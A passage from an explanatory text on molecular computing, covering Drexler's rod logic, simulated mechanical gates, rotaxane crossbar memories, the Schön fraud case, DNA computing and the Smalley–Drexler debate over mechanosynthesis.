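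The table below shows the effect on the benchmark processor if every loss except erasure grows by the same factor. The last column assumes a cubic centimetre packed with processors and cooled at 60 kilowatts, with the clock slowed until the coolant can remove the heat.

| Losses relative to Drexler's | Loss per interlock at full speed (zJ) | Instructions per joule at full speed | Instructions per second in a cooled cubic centimetre |
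|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 5.7 × 10^15 | 10^21 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.8 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^20 |
| 100 | 13 | 6.9 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 130 | 6.9 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^19 |

In the last row, the drag on a rod would exceed the 1 nanonewton its spring exerts, so the designer would have to slow the clock in any case.

Efficiency at full speed falls as fast as the losses rise, but the output of the cooled cube falls much less. A thousandfold increase in losses reduces its output by a factor of about 20. Slowing the clock reduces both the energy per instruction and the number of instructions per second, so the heat falls with the square of the speed. This works only for drag that shrinks as the rods slow down, and losses from parts that snap over bumps would remain.

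The critic agreed that making the parts larger and slower would eventually produce a working machine, but doubted that it would compete with transistors. Larger parts need more power and vibrate at lower frequencies, which are harder to keep out of the motion. Running ten times slower with every force cut in proportion would also reduce the aligning force a hundredfold, to 0.01 nanonewton. Moving a rod 0.7 nanometre against that force would take only 1.7 kT, so errors would be common. The springs that hold the rods therefore have to stay strong even if the drivers slow down.

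Critics have also pointed out that *Nanosystems* mostly analyses isolated parts and the surfaces between them, although a whole assembly can flex. Flexing is a small problem for a compact processor. Thermal motion would deform a solid diamond cube 400 nanometres wide by about 0.0001 nanometre, and a structure a thousand times less stiff by about 0.003 nanometre. Flexing matters more for a long arm that has to place a molecule precisely, because a slight bend at the base causes a larger movement at the tip.

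### Parts that stick or change shape

The physicist Richard Jones has questioned the idea of building small machines from stiff parts. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours than atoms inside the solid, so they tend to shift and form new bonds, which can change the shape of a part a few atoms wide. Surfaces attract one another strongly at this scale, so parts that touch may stick. Thermal motion also constantly jostles the parts. Living cells use soft molecules in water, and their machinery exploits both the stickiness and the thermal motion. Jones takes this as evidence that biology's methods suit the nanoscale and that shrunken versions of ordinary machines do not. He also believes that the estimates of friction and energy loss in *Nanosystems* are substantially too low.

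Supporters of Drexler's approach reply that evolution has worked only in water, so it could not have produced dry, stiff machines. Jones's comparison with cells shows that soft machinery works well, which doesn't rule out stiff machinery. Supporters also cite calculations that predict very little friction between atomically smooth diamond surfaces. Jones has said that one of his remarks about friction referred to devices carved from larger pieces of material, which have rougher surfaces, but he still considers Drexler's treatment too optimistic.

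*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the concern about sticking back to Feynman's 1959 talk, in which he suggested running small bearings dry. In 1987 Drexler examined how a bearing's symmetry affects the force needed to start it turning. If the atoms on a shaft repeat 9 times around its rim and those on the surrounding sleeve repeat 14 times, the bearing has 126 equivalent positions per turn. The energy barriers between these positions are therefore narrow and can be very low. *Nanosystems* extended the analysis to flat surfaces and concluded that careful matching can make both static friction and wear negligible. The Foresight Institute's *towards frictionless nanomachines* cites that conclusion in response to the worry that nanomachines would seize up. It also mentions experiments in which a small vibrating force or an electric field controlled the friction between surfaces.

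Symmetry helps parts slide, but rod logic also needs knobs to meet and separate. Two clean surfaces that attract without bonding typically release about 0.1 joule per square metre when they touch. For a knob with a contact area of half a square nanometre, that is about 50 zJ, or 12 kT. The springs can easily supply enough energy to separate the knobs, so they would not jam permanently. If the knobs separate gradually, the machine can recover most of the energy, but if they snap apart, much of the 50 zJ becomes heat. That heat would be more than twenty times the rod's whole energy budget for a cycle, and Drexler's table of losses omits it. Designs that use buckling springs or links avoid this loss because their parts do not collide.

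Hydrogen atoms can tie up the loose bonds on a diamond surface, which largely prevents the rearrangement Jones describes. The simulated rotary joint had these hydrogen atoms and held together while it turned, but the simulation covered only nanoseconds. More exact quantum calculations rarely cover more than picoseconds, and they can be off by a few per cent even for simple electrical properties. Surfaces can also make a tiny part piezoelectric, so bending it produces a voltage, and this can make the part stiffer or softer than a smooth model predicts.

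If rods had to be twice as thick in every direction to keep their shape, the processor would need eight times the volume and mass. The figures per litre and per kilogram for solidly packed processors would fall by the same factor. The figure for a cooled cubic centimetre running at full speed would change much less, because its processors fill only about 6 per cent of the space.

### Simulated gates under thermal noise

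Seet and colleagues used simulations to test another assumption, that a mechanical gate can work at gigahertz speeds despite thermal motion. They modeled the gate as rigid clusters of beads joined by stiff springs, with bead masses of 14, 41 and 120 atomic mass units. The simulation runs in steps of 3.4 femtoseconds and uses the fluctuation-dissipation theorem to calculate the strength of the random thermal kicks from the air drag.

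They first checked that the model obeyed the Landauer limit. A clock-driven mechanism overwrote a stored bit, and as the clock slowed, the average work this took approached kT ln 2, both at room temperature and at twice that absolute temperature. Running the process backwards recovered nearly the same amount of work but randomised the bit.

The NAND gate has a pair of freely turning wings that connect both inputs to the output. If either input is 0, the wings can swivel and the output goes to 1. If both inputs are 1, the wings have no room to swivel and force the output to 0. Like a rod logic gate, the NAND gate preserves its inputs.

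The team ran 120,000 trials at 1.44 gigahertz and found no errors even at four times room temperature. At six times room temperature, the worst case failed about twice in 10,000 trials. If errors follow the usual exp(−E/kT) rule, that failure rate implies that at room temperature the barrier is about 51 kT and the error probability is about 10^-22.

Connecting gates made errors much more common. When the output of one gate fed straight into the next, a chain of two gave the wrong answer 4.6 per cent of the time at room temperature, and a chain of three 12.9 per cent. Linked parts behave like springs joined end to end, so a longer chain is softer. The signal also had too little time to reach the last gate before the clock forced it to settle. Timing each gate separately and adding a booster to strengthen its output solved both problems, and chains of four ran without an error in 60,000 trials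 at up to three times room temperature.

The half-adder needed extra boosters, which increased its signal delay by 20 per cent and then by another 17 per cent. The final version made no errors in 4,800 trials of each transition at twice room temperature. At three times room temperature, the worst transition failed about twice in 1,000 trials. The same extrapolation gives roughly one error in 10^8 at room temperature. At that rate, a processor performing 10^15 operations a second would make about ten million errors a second, so the circuit would need stiffer parts or stronger clock forces before a computer could be built from it.

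The work needed to run the gates fell roughly in proportion to the clock speed, which supports the assumption behind slowing an overheated machine. The simulation cannot confirm the size of the losses, because its clusters are rigid and have no internal vibrations to carry energy away. Drexler attributes half of a rod's estimated energy loss to vibration. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to turn the external dipoles, on the grounds that one drive could serve many gates at once.

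### Logic with vibrating beams

Larger mechanical devices can test the thermodynamics without atomically precise parts. In 2016 researchers reported a gate made from a micro-cantilever, a flexible beam like those in atomic force microscopes, that lost less than kT when it switched. This supports the claim that a mechanical gate can lose very little energy. But the cantilever is far bigger and slower than one of Drexler's rods and has no sliding surfaces, so it does not test his figures for friction or speed.

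Serra-Garcia (2019), in *Turing complete mechanical processor via automated nonlinear system design*, went further towards a complete computer, though only in a numerical model of masses, springs and dampers. The amplitude of a vibration represents each bit, with 36.5 to 67 per cent of a reference value meaning 0 and 92 to 102.5 per cent meaning 1. A NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0, uses an oscillator to connect a vibrating source to the next gate. The oscillator passes energy on only when it resonates with the source. Strong vibrations at the inputs shift its natural frequency and so cut off the flow of energy.

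The simplest gate worked well alone, but connected gates failed, as they had for Seet and colleagues. Each gate changed the apparent stiffness of the gate driving it, which disturbed the driving gate's frequency. Serra-Garcia redesigned the gate and used existing software to translate ordinary code into a network of such gates. The largest network was an 8-bit processor that could be programmed to run any computation its memory allowed, and in simulation it found prime numbers. The simulation did not test whether the processor would tolerate small manufacturing defects.

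Vibrations take time to build up and die away, which limits the speed of this scheme. A gate needs about 500 periods to settle. At 5 gigahertz that would be 100 nanoseconds, a thousand times longer than a rod takes to switch. The bits also have to keep vibrating, which uses energy even when their values don't change. Serra-Garcia estimates that a nanomechanical resonator gives off about a picowatt of heat. At that power, one resonator would lose 100 zJ while its gate settled, about 35 times the Landauer limit.

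## Rival molecular computers: molecular electronics and DNA

Rod logic and Merkle's links exist only as designs and simulations, but researchers have built two other kinds of molecular computer. Molecular electronics uses electric currents, as ordinary chips do, but with molecules as the switches. DNA computing stores data in the order of DNA's four bases and processes it with chemical reactions in a test tube. Early estimates for both were as striking as Drexler's, but researchers then had trouble making the parts, connecting them and using them more than once.

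### A molecule that conducts one way

Arieh Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner proposed an early molecular component in *Molecular rectifiers* (1974). A rectifier lets current through more easily in one direction than the other. Their molecule has a donor, which gives up electrons easily, and an acceptor, which accepts them easily. A short bridge of single bonds keeps the two ends electrically separate, but electrons can tunnel across it. Tunneling is a quantum effect that lets a particle cross a barrier it lacks the energy to get over.

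When the molecule sits between two metal contacts, current flows more easily in one direction. In that direction, one contact puts an electron onto the acceptor while the other removes one from the donor, and the extra electron then tunnels across the bridge to fill the vacancy on the donor. To drive current the other way, the contacts would have to force an electron onto the donor and pull one off the acceptor, which takes a much higher voltage. Aviram and Ratner calculated the molecule's response to a voltage and found that it should rectify. Nobody synthesised that molecule, and chemists needed more than twenty years to prove that a related one works. The early examples rectified poorly.

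Rectifiers can form AND and OR gates but not NOT. They also cannot strengthen a signal, which weakens as it passes from gate to gate. A transistor can form a NOT gate and strengthen a signal, because a small voltage on its third contact controls a larger current between the other two. Attaching three contacts to one molecule is very difficult, so most builders of molecular circuits used two.

### Crossing wires

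A crossbar has one set of parallel wires laid across another at right angles, with a layer of molecules between them. Each crossing is a junction identified by its two wires, so 400 wires crossing 400 others can address 160,000 junctions. A junction can hold a bit if its molecules can switch between conducting well and conducting poorly.

To write a bit, the operator splits the switching voltage between two wires. If switching takes 2 volts, one wire receives +1 volt and the other −1 volt. Only the junction where they cross gets the full 2 volts. The others on those wires get 1 volt, which must be too little to switch them. To read a bit, the operator applies a much smaller voltage and measures the current.

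A junction can be misread because the wires connect every junction to every other. Suppose the junction at row 1, column 1 is off and should carry almost no current. If the junctions at row 1, column 2, at row 2, column 2, and at row 2, column 1 are all on, current can flow around through them and make the first junction appear to be on. A rectifier at every junction blocks this detour, because the current would have to pass backwards through the junction at row 2, column 2.

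Crossbars can be built with imperfect chemistry because an operator can test every junction and avoid the bad ones. In *Ultra-dense crossbar molecular memory circuits*, Green gives the example of Teramac, an experimental Hewlett-Packard computer. It had nearly a quarter of a million hardware defects, but it worked reliably once software had found them and configured the computer to avoid them.

### Single-use logic gates

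Collier, Wong and colleagues (1999), in *Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates*, made logic gates from junctions of this kind. They laid aluminium wires 6 micrometres wide on silica, covered them with a layer of rotaxanes one molecule thick, and deposited wires of titanium and aluminium across the top. A rotaxane is a molecule in which a ring encircles a dumbbell-shaped axle, whose bulky ends stop the ring from slipping off. Each junction contained several million of these molecules.

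A new junction conducted when the team applied a negative voltage, because electrons could tunnel through energy levels in the molecules. A positive voltage of 0.7 volt or more oxidised the molecules, removing electrons from them. This permanently eliminated those levels and reduced the current at −2 volts by a factor of 60 to 80. The team configured AND and OR gates by opening some junctions and leaving others closed. The AND gate's output current was about 15 times as high for a 1 as for a 0, whereas the ratio would have been at most 2 with a network of ordinary resistors. The OR gate's output current was at least 30 times as high for a 1 as for a 0.

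More than 95 per cent of the junctions worked, but each could switch only once, like a fuse, so they could store a fixed program but not changing data. The rings also seemed unnecessary for switching, since axles without rings behaved similarly. The following year, Collier, Mattersteig and colleagues (2000), in *A [2]catenane-based solid state electronically reconfigurable switch*, described a junction made with catenanes, molecules consisting of two interlocked rings. It opened at +2 volts, closed at −2 volts and could repeat the cycle many times.

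### The Schön case

Neither of these devices could amplify a signal. From about 2000, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs reported results that seemed to solve this problem, including transistors made from single molecules. Other groups could not reproduce his work, and in spring 2002 physicists noticed that graphs in different papers looked suspiciously alike.

Bell Labs appointed a committee of five scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, to examine the disputed papers. The committee presented its findings in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002). According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002), the committee considered 24 allegations involving 25 papers and found misconduct in 16. In one paper, two curves that should have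 come from separate measurements differed only by a constant factor of 3.96, except at a single point. The American Physical Society later reported that even the bumps caused by random noise matched.

Schön had kept no primary data files or working devices, so the committee did not rule on whether the effects he reported were real. It cleared his co-authors of misconduct, and Bell Labs fired him on 25 September 2002. The exposure of the fraud discredited his evidence for single-molecule transistors but did not show that such transistors were impossible. The crossbar experiments came from other laboratories and did not depend on his results.

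### The 160-kilobit memory

In January 2007, James Heath's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Fraser Stoddart's at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a crossbar of 400 silicon wires and 400 titanium wires, each 16 nanometres wide and spaced 33 nanometres centre to centre. The crossbar had 160,000 junctions in an area about the size of a white blood cell, a density of 10^11 per square centimetre. Memory chips of the time held around 1.5 × 10^9 bits per square centimetre, and Caltech compared the new circuit to what the industry might make in 2020.

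These rotaxanes did switch by moving their rings, as Green explains. The ring carries four positive charges and usually sits around a part of the axle that easily loses electrons. With the ring there, the molecule conducts poorly, which represents 0. A pulse of about +1.5 volts removes an electron from that part, leaving it with a positive charge that pushes the ring to a second site. The molecule then conducts better, which represents 1. A pulse of −1.5 volts sends the ring back.

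Without that pulse, the ring returns when thermal motion carries it over an energy barrier of 22.5 kilocalories per mole, or about 38 kT at room temperature. The standard formula for chemical reaction rates predicts that this takes about 80 minutes. The team measured 90 minutes, give or take 40, which supports the view that the rings stored the bits. In Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*, Green noted that commercial flash memory keeps its contents for years.

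The team could test only a small part of the circuit. Lithography, the usual patterning method for chips, could not make contacts fine enough to touch single nanowires, so each contact touched two to four. The team could therefore address junctions only in groups, usually of nine. *Molecular Electronic Crossbar Memory Circuits*, a thesis chapter by another member of the team, reports tests of 128 such groups, containing less than 1 per cent of the junctions. About half the groups showed some switching, and a quarter passed as good, carrying at least 1.5 times as much current in the 1 state as in the 0 state. The team used 24 good groups to store the letters "CIT" in standard computer code.

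The advertised density counts every junction. Counting only groups of nine that passed the test gives about 3 × 10^9 working bits per square centimetre, roughly twice the density of ordinary memory chips in 2005. A circuit that could select individual wires would raise this figure. Green's group had already built one separately, but adding it would have made a difficult manufacturing process even harder.

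Most of the good groups also failed after about six cycles of writing and erasing, and none lasted more than ten. Since the ring takes about a millisecond to move, a bit rewritten at full speed would fail within a few hundredths of a second.

### Contacts, variability and yield

A molecular junction's behaviour depends on its contacts as well as on the molecule. In the 1999 experiment, replacing the titanium in the top contact with aluminium destroyed the switching. Later experiments linked the switching to the ring's movement only when one electrode was silicon or carbon. With metal on both sides, the current could change for other reasons, so a switching signal alone did not show that the molecule had switched. Depositing hot metal onto a layer one molecule thick can also damage the molecules. The 2007 team shielded them with the titanium layer, although the titanium reacted with some of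 their end groups.

Small differences between junctions cause large differences in current. Tunnelling current falls roughly exponentially with distance, and in a typical organic molecule an extra tenth of a nanometre can reduce it by a factor of two or three. Green estimated that each junction in the memory contained only about 350 molecules, compared with several million in the 1999 junctions. He blamed most of the memory's defects on variations of less than a nanometre in the etching of the upper wires. He also suggested that molecules near a junction's edge were more exposed to damage. Small junctions have proportionally more edge, which might explain why larger ones lasted longer, for 100 to 1,000 cycles.

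Larger circuits are more likely to contain defects. If each junction has a 95 per cent chance of working, as in the 1999 devices, the chance that every junction in a 100-junction circuit works is only about 0.6 per cent. DeHon and Naeimi (2005), in *Seven Strategies for Tolerating Highly Defective Fabrication*, expected defect rates of 1 to 15 per cent at this scale and proposed ways to replace bad wires with good ones. Three-quarters of the groups tested in 2007 failed, well above that range. The crossbar still needed ordinary transistors to select its wires, restore weak signals and run the tests, and those transistors took up space that the molecules were meant to save.

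In research, chemists still use single-molecule junctions to follow reactions and detect biological molecules. The 7,694-atom transistor that Allis presented in 2025 would supply the amplification that crossbars lack, but it is only a design. Meanwhile, silicon memory kept getting denser, which left less reason to solve the remaining problems.

### Processors made of nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes took molecular electronics further, because a nanotube can replace the silicon channel in an otherwise familiar transistor. A voltage on the transistor's gate controls the current through the tube, so the device can amplify a signal. The main obstacle is that about a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch conduct like metals because of how their sheet of carbon atoms is rolled, and the gate cannot turn these off.

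In 2013 Max Shulaker, Subhasish Mitra and colleagues at Stanford built a computer from 178 nanotube transistors. They removed the metallic tubes by switching the others off and passing enough current through the transistors to burn out the tubes that still conducted. The computer handled one bit at a time at about a thousand cycles a second, and could switch between counting and sorting numbers. In 2019 Shulaker's group, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 transistors that ran standard instructions. They chose combinations of gates that metallic tubes disturb least, which lowered the required proportion of non-metallic tubes from 99.999999 to 99.99 per cent, a level suppliers could achieve.

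In 2024 researchers at Peking University reported a nanotube chip with 3,000 transistors that performs the multiplications used in neural networks. The 2019 processor had about a ten-millionth as many transistors as the largest silicon chips of the mid-2020s. Nanotube processors also don't test the density that molecular electronics promised, because lithography sets the size of each transistor. Most of the transistors contain many tubes side by side, which averages out the differences between tubes. This avoids the variability that made the crossbar fail, but it makes each transistor far larger than a molecule.

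### Adleman's seven cities

In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to solve a small case of the directed Hamiltonian path problem. The American Mathematical Society's *The ABC of DNA Computing* explains the problem with an airline's route map. Given a set of cities and one-way flights between them, the task is to find a journey from a given first city to a given last city that visits every other city exactly once. No known method solves every large case quickly.

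Adleman's map had seven cities, numbered 0 to 6. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 DNA bases. The strand for a flight consisted of the second half of the departure city's sequence followed by the first half of the arrival city's, except that flights from city 0 or to city 6 used that city's whole sequence. He then followed five steps.

1. He mixed the flight strands with splints, which are strands complementary to the city sequences. DNA bases pair in a fixed way, so the splint for city 3 holds the end of a flight into city 3 against the start of a flight out of it. An enzyme joined the two flights, and longer chains formed in the same way, each representing a random journey.
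2. He used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly copies DNA lying between two chosen sequences, to multiply the journeys that began at city 0 and ended at city 6.
3. He used an electric field to draw the DNA through a gel, in which short molecules travel faster than long ones, and cut out the band 140 base pairs long. Seven cities of 20 bases each make 140.
4. He separated the double strands and mixed them with magnetic beads carrying the complement of city 1's sequence. Only journeys that included city 1 stuck to the beads. He repeated this for cities 2, 3, 4 and 5.
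5. He copied whatever remained and ran it through a gel. Any DNA at this point meant that a valid journey existed.

To read the order of the cities, Adleman ran separate PCR reactions from city 0 to each of the other cities and measured the lengths of the copies. A 40-base copy meant the city came second in the journey, and a 60-base copy meant it came third. The order was 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. After step 3, the sample still seemed to contain a shorter journey that missed city 2, but step 4 removed it.

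The experiment took about seven days, including a full day for the step that used beads. Adleman estimated that the first step had joined about 10^14 pairs of strands, and he counted each joining as one operation. He thought 10^20 or more operations were entirely plausible with more DNA, at a rate more than a thousand times that of the fastest supercomputers of the day, which performed about 10^12 operations a second.

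He also estimated that each joining uses about 8 kilocalories per mole, which is 56 zJ, or 19 times the Landauer limit. One joule would therefore be enough for about 2 × 10^19 joinings, compared with at most 10^9 operations per joule for a supercomputer. He put DNA's storage density at about one bit per cubic nanometre, so each bit takes up a fortieth of the space it needs in Drexler's register.

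A joining does far less useful work than a computer operation, however. With the first and last cities fixed, the other five can be ordered in only 120 ways, and a 1994 desktop computer running a million operations a second could have checked them all in about a millisecond. Most of the 10^14 joinings made duplicate copies of a few journeys. The energy figure also covers only the joining reaction, which used about 6 microjoules in total. Warming a tenth of a millilitre of water by one degree takes 0.4 joule, and PCR heats and cools its samples many times. Adleman acknowledged that it was unclear whether such low-energy operations could solve real problems, and that multiplying two 100-digit numbers with the available chemistry would be daunting.

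### Why 200 cities would outweigh the Earth

The following year, the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis pointed out that solving the problem this way for 200 cities would take DNA weighing more than the Earth. The method generates every possible route at once, so it needs at least one strand for each.

Suppose that two flights leave each city, the average on Adleman's map. A journey through n cities then involves n − 1 choices between two flights, which gives 2^(n−1) possible journeys. Each strand has 20n bases, and a base weighs about 5.5 × 10^-25 kilogram. The least amount of DNA is therefore

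mass ≈ 2^(n−1) × 20n × 5.5 × 10^-25 kg

| Cities | Possible journeys | DNA needed, at one strand each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 64 | 5 × 10^-21 kg |
| 50 | 6 × 10^14 | 0.3 mg |
| 70 | 6 × 10^20 | 0.5 kg |
| 100 | 6 × 10^29 | 700,000 tonnes |
| 150 | 7 × 10^44 | a fifth of the Earth's mass |
| 200 | 8 × 10^59 | 3 × 10^14 times the Earth's mass |

Every extra city doubles the number of strands. Shorter sequences help very little. Four bases are enough to label 200 cities, but using only four would cut the last figure just fivefold. More flights per city greatly increase the number of orders to try, which would reach about 10^370 if flights connected every pair of 200 cities.

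Boneh et al. (1996) also judged that Adleman's method used too many strands for large problems. The alternative methods they tabulated for testing whether any input makes a logic circuit output 1 still needed 2^n strands for n input bits. Any machine that searches by brute force, including a nanocomputer, has the same limitation, since a thousand times as much hardware adds only about ten cities. An electronic computer can be programmed to discard hopeless journeys early, whereas Adleman's chemistry had to build every journey before rejecting any.

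### Circuits that swap strands

Researchers therefore turned from searching with DNA to building logic circuits with it. The basic reaction, strand displacement, starts with a double helix in which one strand is longer than the other, leaving a few unpaired bases called a toehold. An incoming strand that matches the entire longer strand binds to the toehold and then takes over the remaining bases one by one, until the shorter strand comes off. The released strand can be the input to another gate. The reaction needs no enzymes.

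An AND gate requires two displacements in sequence. The first input releases a strand that was covering a second toehold, and the second input binds there and releases the output. In an OR gate, either input can release the same output. The circuit cannot easily detect a missing strand, so designers often use one strand for a 0 and another for a 1, just as Merkle's links use two bars for each bit.

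Each extra base in the toehold makes the reaction about ten times faster, up to about six or seven bases. At that length, the rate reaches a few million per second at a concentration of one mole per litre. DNA circuits use far lower concentrations, often around 100 nanomoles per litre, so a step takes seconds to minutes. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at Caltech built a circuit of 130 strands that calculated the square root of a four-bit number, rounded down, over several hours.

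Qian's group later built neural networks from DNA. In 2018 she and Kevin Cherry represented a 10 × 10 picture by adding a strand for each dark square. The concentrations of other strands acted as weights, setting how much each square contributed to the total for each possible digit. The totals then cancelled one another until only the largest remained. The network could identify handwritten digits from 1 to 9, and in some tests it still succeeded when 30 of the 100 squares were wrong. A conventional computer had calculated the weights. In 2025 Cherry and Qian reported a DNA network that learned from examples supplied as molecules, stored what it had learned as concentrations, and used those concentrations to classify 100-bit patterns.

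Like the 1999 rotaxane gates, most of these circuits could be used only once. Each displacement releases energy stored in the unpaired bases, and the reaction stops when all the strands are bound to their most stable partners. Adding fresh fuel strands can restart a circuit, but waste builds up. In 2025 Tianqi Song and Qian showed that heat can recharge the circuits instead. Heating separates the strands, and during cooling some fold back on themselves before they can bind to their partners, which traps them in a high-energy state, ready to react again. Circuits with more than 200 kinds of molecule recharged within minutes and ran for at least 16 rounds.

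Recharging is convenient but inefficient. Heating a tenth of a millilitre of water by 70 degrees takes about 30 joules, and one round of such a circuit produces a single classification or a few output bits. Even without the heating, each gate operation uses far more energy than a single molecular step because it involves many identical molecules. At 100 nanomoles per litre, the same volume contains about 6 × 10^12 copies of a strand. If each displacement releases roughly 50 zJ, the energy of binding a toehold of about five bases, one gate operation uses 3 × 10^-7 joule. The copies make the output reliable and bright enough to measure, but they cancel the advantage of low-energy molecular steps.

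### Comparison with rod logic

The rod logic figures in the table are Drexler's, with the interlock loss corrected. The crossbar energy is a minimum, calculated for one electron moving through 1.5 volts in each of 350 molecules. The pulses in the tests lasted a fifth of a second and probably used much more energy.

| | Density | Speed | Energy per operation | What researchers have built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
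| Rod logic | 6 × 10^19 interlocks per cm³ | 0.1 ns per movement | 0.13 zJ per interlock | Nothing |
| Rotaxane crossbar | 10^11 junctions per cm² | About 1 ms per switching | At least 84,000 zJ per bit written | A 160,000-junction memory, with a quarter of the tested groups working |
| Adleman's DNA search | About 1 bit per nm³ | 7 days per answer | 56 zJ per joining, excluding laboratory equipment | A solution for seven cities |
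| Strand-displacement circuits | 6 × 10^13 copies of each strand per cm³ | Seconds to minutes per step | About 50 zJ per strand, 3 × 10^14 zJ per gate | Logic circuits and neural networks with hundreds of kinds of strand |

The rotaxane is the closest of these devices to a logic rod, since it stores a bit in the position of a ring that slides along an axle. Its measured switching time is about ten million times the time calculated for Drexler's rod. This does not show that rods would be slow, because a driver would push each rod, while the rotaxane's ring, once repelled by the charge, depends on random thermal motion to reach its new site.

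## The Smalley–Drexler debate and the official assessments

Ordinary chemistry was enough to make the rotaxane memory and the DNA circuits, but nobody knows how to make a logic rod or a molecular lock that way, so Drexler's and Merkle's designs depend on mechanosynthesis. Between 2001 and 2003, Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley publicly debated whether mechanosynthesis can work. Smalley, of Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which include ball-shaped carbon molecules.

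Smalley and Drexler disagreed about manufacturing, and neither discussed whether rods or linkages could do logic. Drexler claimed that a machine can hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot and make it bond there, and that repeating this with different molecules could build an enormous range of products, including more such machines. Smalley denied both claims. A machine that builds almost anything needs many reliable reactions, but building a computer might require far fewer, since the rotary joint that Hogg and colleagues simulated contains only carbon and hydrogen.

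### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (*Scientific American*, 2001). He described a tiny robot that builds things, including copies of itself, by picking up atoms and putting them in place, perhaps a billion a second. The bonds around any atom depend on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so a robot that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, and Smalley supposed that it would need another arm for each. The arms are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the reaction region, which is only about a nanometre wide. He called this the fat fingers problem. In his sticky fingers problem, the atom bonds to the hand that carries it, and the hand often cannot release it in the right spot.

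He concluded that such robots were impossible. Finney (2001) copied out long passages in a message to an online discussion group and remarked that they contained little new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

Smalley was right that a reaction depends on all the atoms around it, but each atom doesn't need its own finger, because neighbouring atoms already hold one another in place through their bonds. Drexler's machine also used a single stiff arm, not a bundle of fingers. In a 1991 description that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, the arm holds a tool loaded with a few atoms, presses it against the workpiece until a chemical reaction transfers them, then swaps the spent tool for a fresh one. The fat fingers argument is therefore an objection to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His popular account did make the confusion easy, because in it an imaginary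 observer watches two atoms jump from the arm to the workpiece.

The sticky fingers argument applies to Drexler's machine in a weaker form. A tool has to hold its cargo firmly on the way and then release it, which it will do if the cargo binds more strongly to the workpiece. Drexler's description set a target of one error in 10^12 operations. By the usual exp(−E/kT) rule, thermal motion would leave the cargo on the tool at that rate if the workpiece held it more strongly than the tool did by 28 kT, or about 114 zJ, which is a fifth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Stickiness therefore limits the choice of tools but does not rule them all out.

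Drexler supplied an example for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, where Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced his later exchange with Smalley. The tool carries a carbene, a fragment that ends in a very reactive carbon atom. To deposit carbon, it takes three steps:

1. The arm moves the carbene to a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it bonds without having to cross an energy barrier.
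2. The arm twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds that still join the carbon to the tool.
3. The arm pulls away and breaks the other.

This is a definite answer to the question of how a tool could let go, but it was a proposal and not an experiment.

### The argument from ribosomes

In a 2003 open letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting his work. He wrote that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes are the molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in living cells.

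Ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom, so Smalley's general argument fails. This doesn't establish that a dry, stiff machine could do the same, because a ribosome works in water and joins a small set of building blocks into a chain.

Smalley replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* that December. He apologised for any offence and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He extended the fingers argument to larger building blocks, saying they would need more fingers because they have more atoms. This repeated the earlier mistake, since the atoms of a larger block also hold one another in place.

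Smalley did accept that an assembler using something like enzymes or ribosomes could do precise chemistry. Drexler's organisation, by then called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, presented this as a concession. The concession was narrow, because Smalley went on to argue that such an assembler could only do the chemistry of living things.

### Whether precise chemistry needs water

Smalley asked where the assembler would get its enzymes, how it would pick the right one, and how it would notice a damaged one and correct its errors. He also argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water. He pointed out that living things do not make silicon crystals, steel or titanium. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that, in his words, "has eluded us for centuries".

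Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Instead, computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reacting molecules together, which he called machine-phase chemistry. The argument about water therefore did not apply to the factory he had described, although his own comparison with enzymes had prompted it. It does bear on his route to that factory, because he expected the earliest machines to assemble themselves in solution, and those machines would have to make parts for successors that work without a solvent.

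Smalley's argument is wrong as a general claim about chemistry. Drexler noted that chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react at a surface and leave a solid, can produce diamond, metals and semiconductors. A US National Research Council committee later gave a biological counterexample in the review described below. The protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis works in a boundary region that the committee did not count as a watery environment, where the electric field exceeds 20 million volts per metre.

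In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that some scientists endorsed Smalley's conclusions, though none had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. But vapour deposition doesn't settle the dispute in Drexler's favour, because it grows a crystal without controlling where each fragment lands.

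### How selective the reactions would have to be

Drexler argued for that kind of control on the grounds that a machine can keep molecules away from everything except their intended partners and line them up to collide in the best orientation more than 10^12 times a second. He claimed that suitably chosen reactions could then run at about a million steps a second, as reliably as digital switching.

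A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. At a million steps a second, a tool spends at most a microsecond at each site, which allows about a million collisions. If each collision succeeds with probability exp(−E/kT), where E is the reaction's energy barrier, the wanted reaction fails less than once in 10^12 steps only if its barrier is below about 10 kT. Any unwanted reaction must have a barrier above about 41 kT to occur less than once in 10^12 steps.

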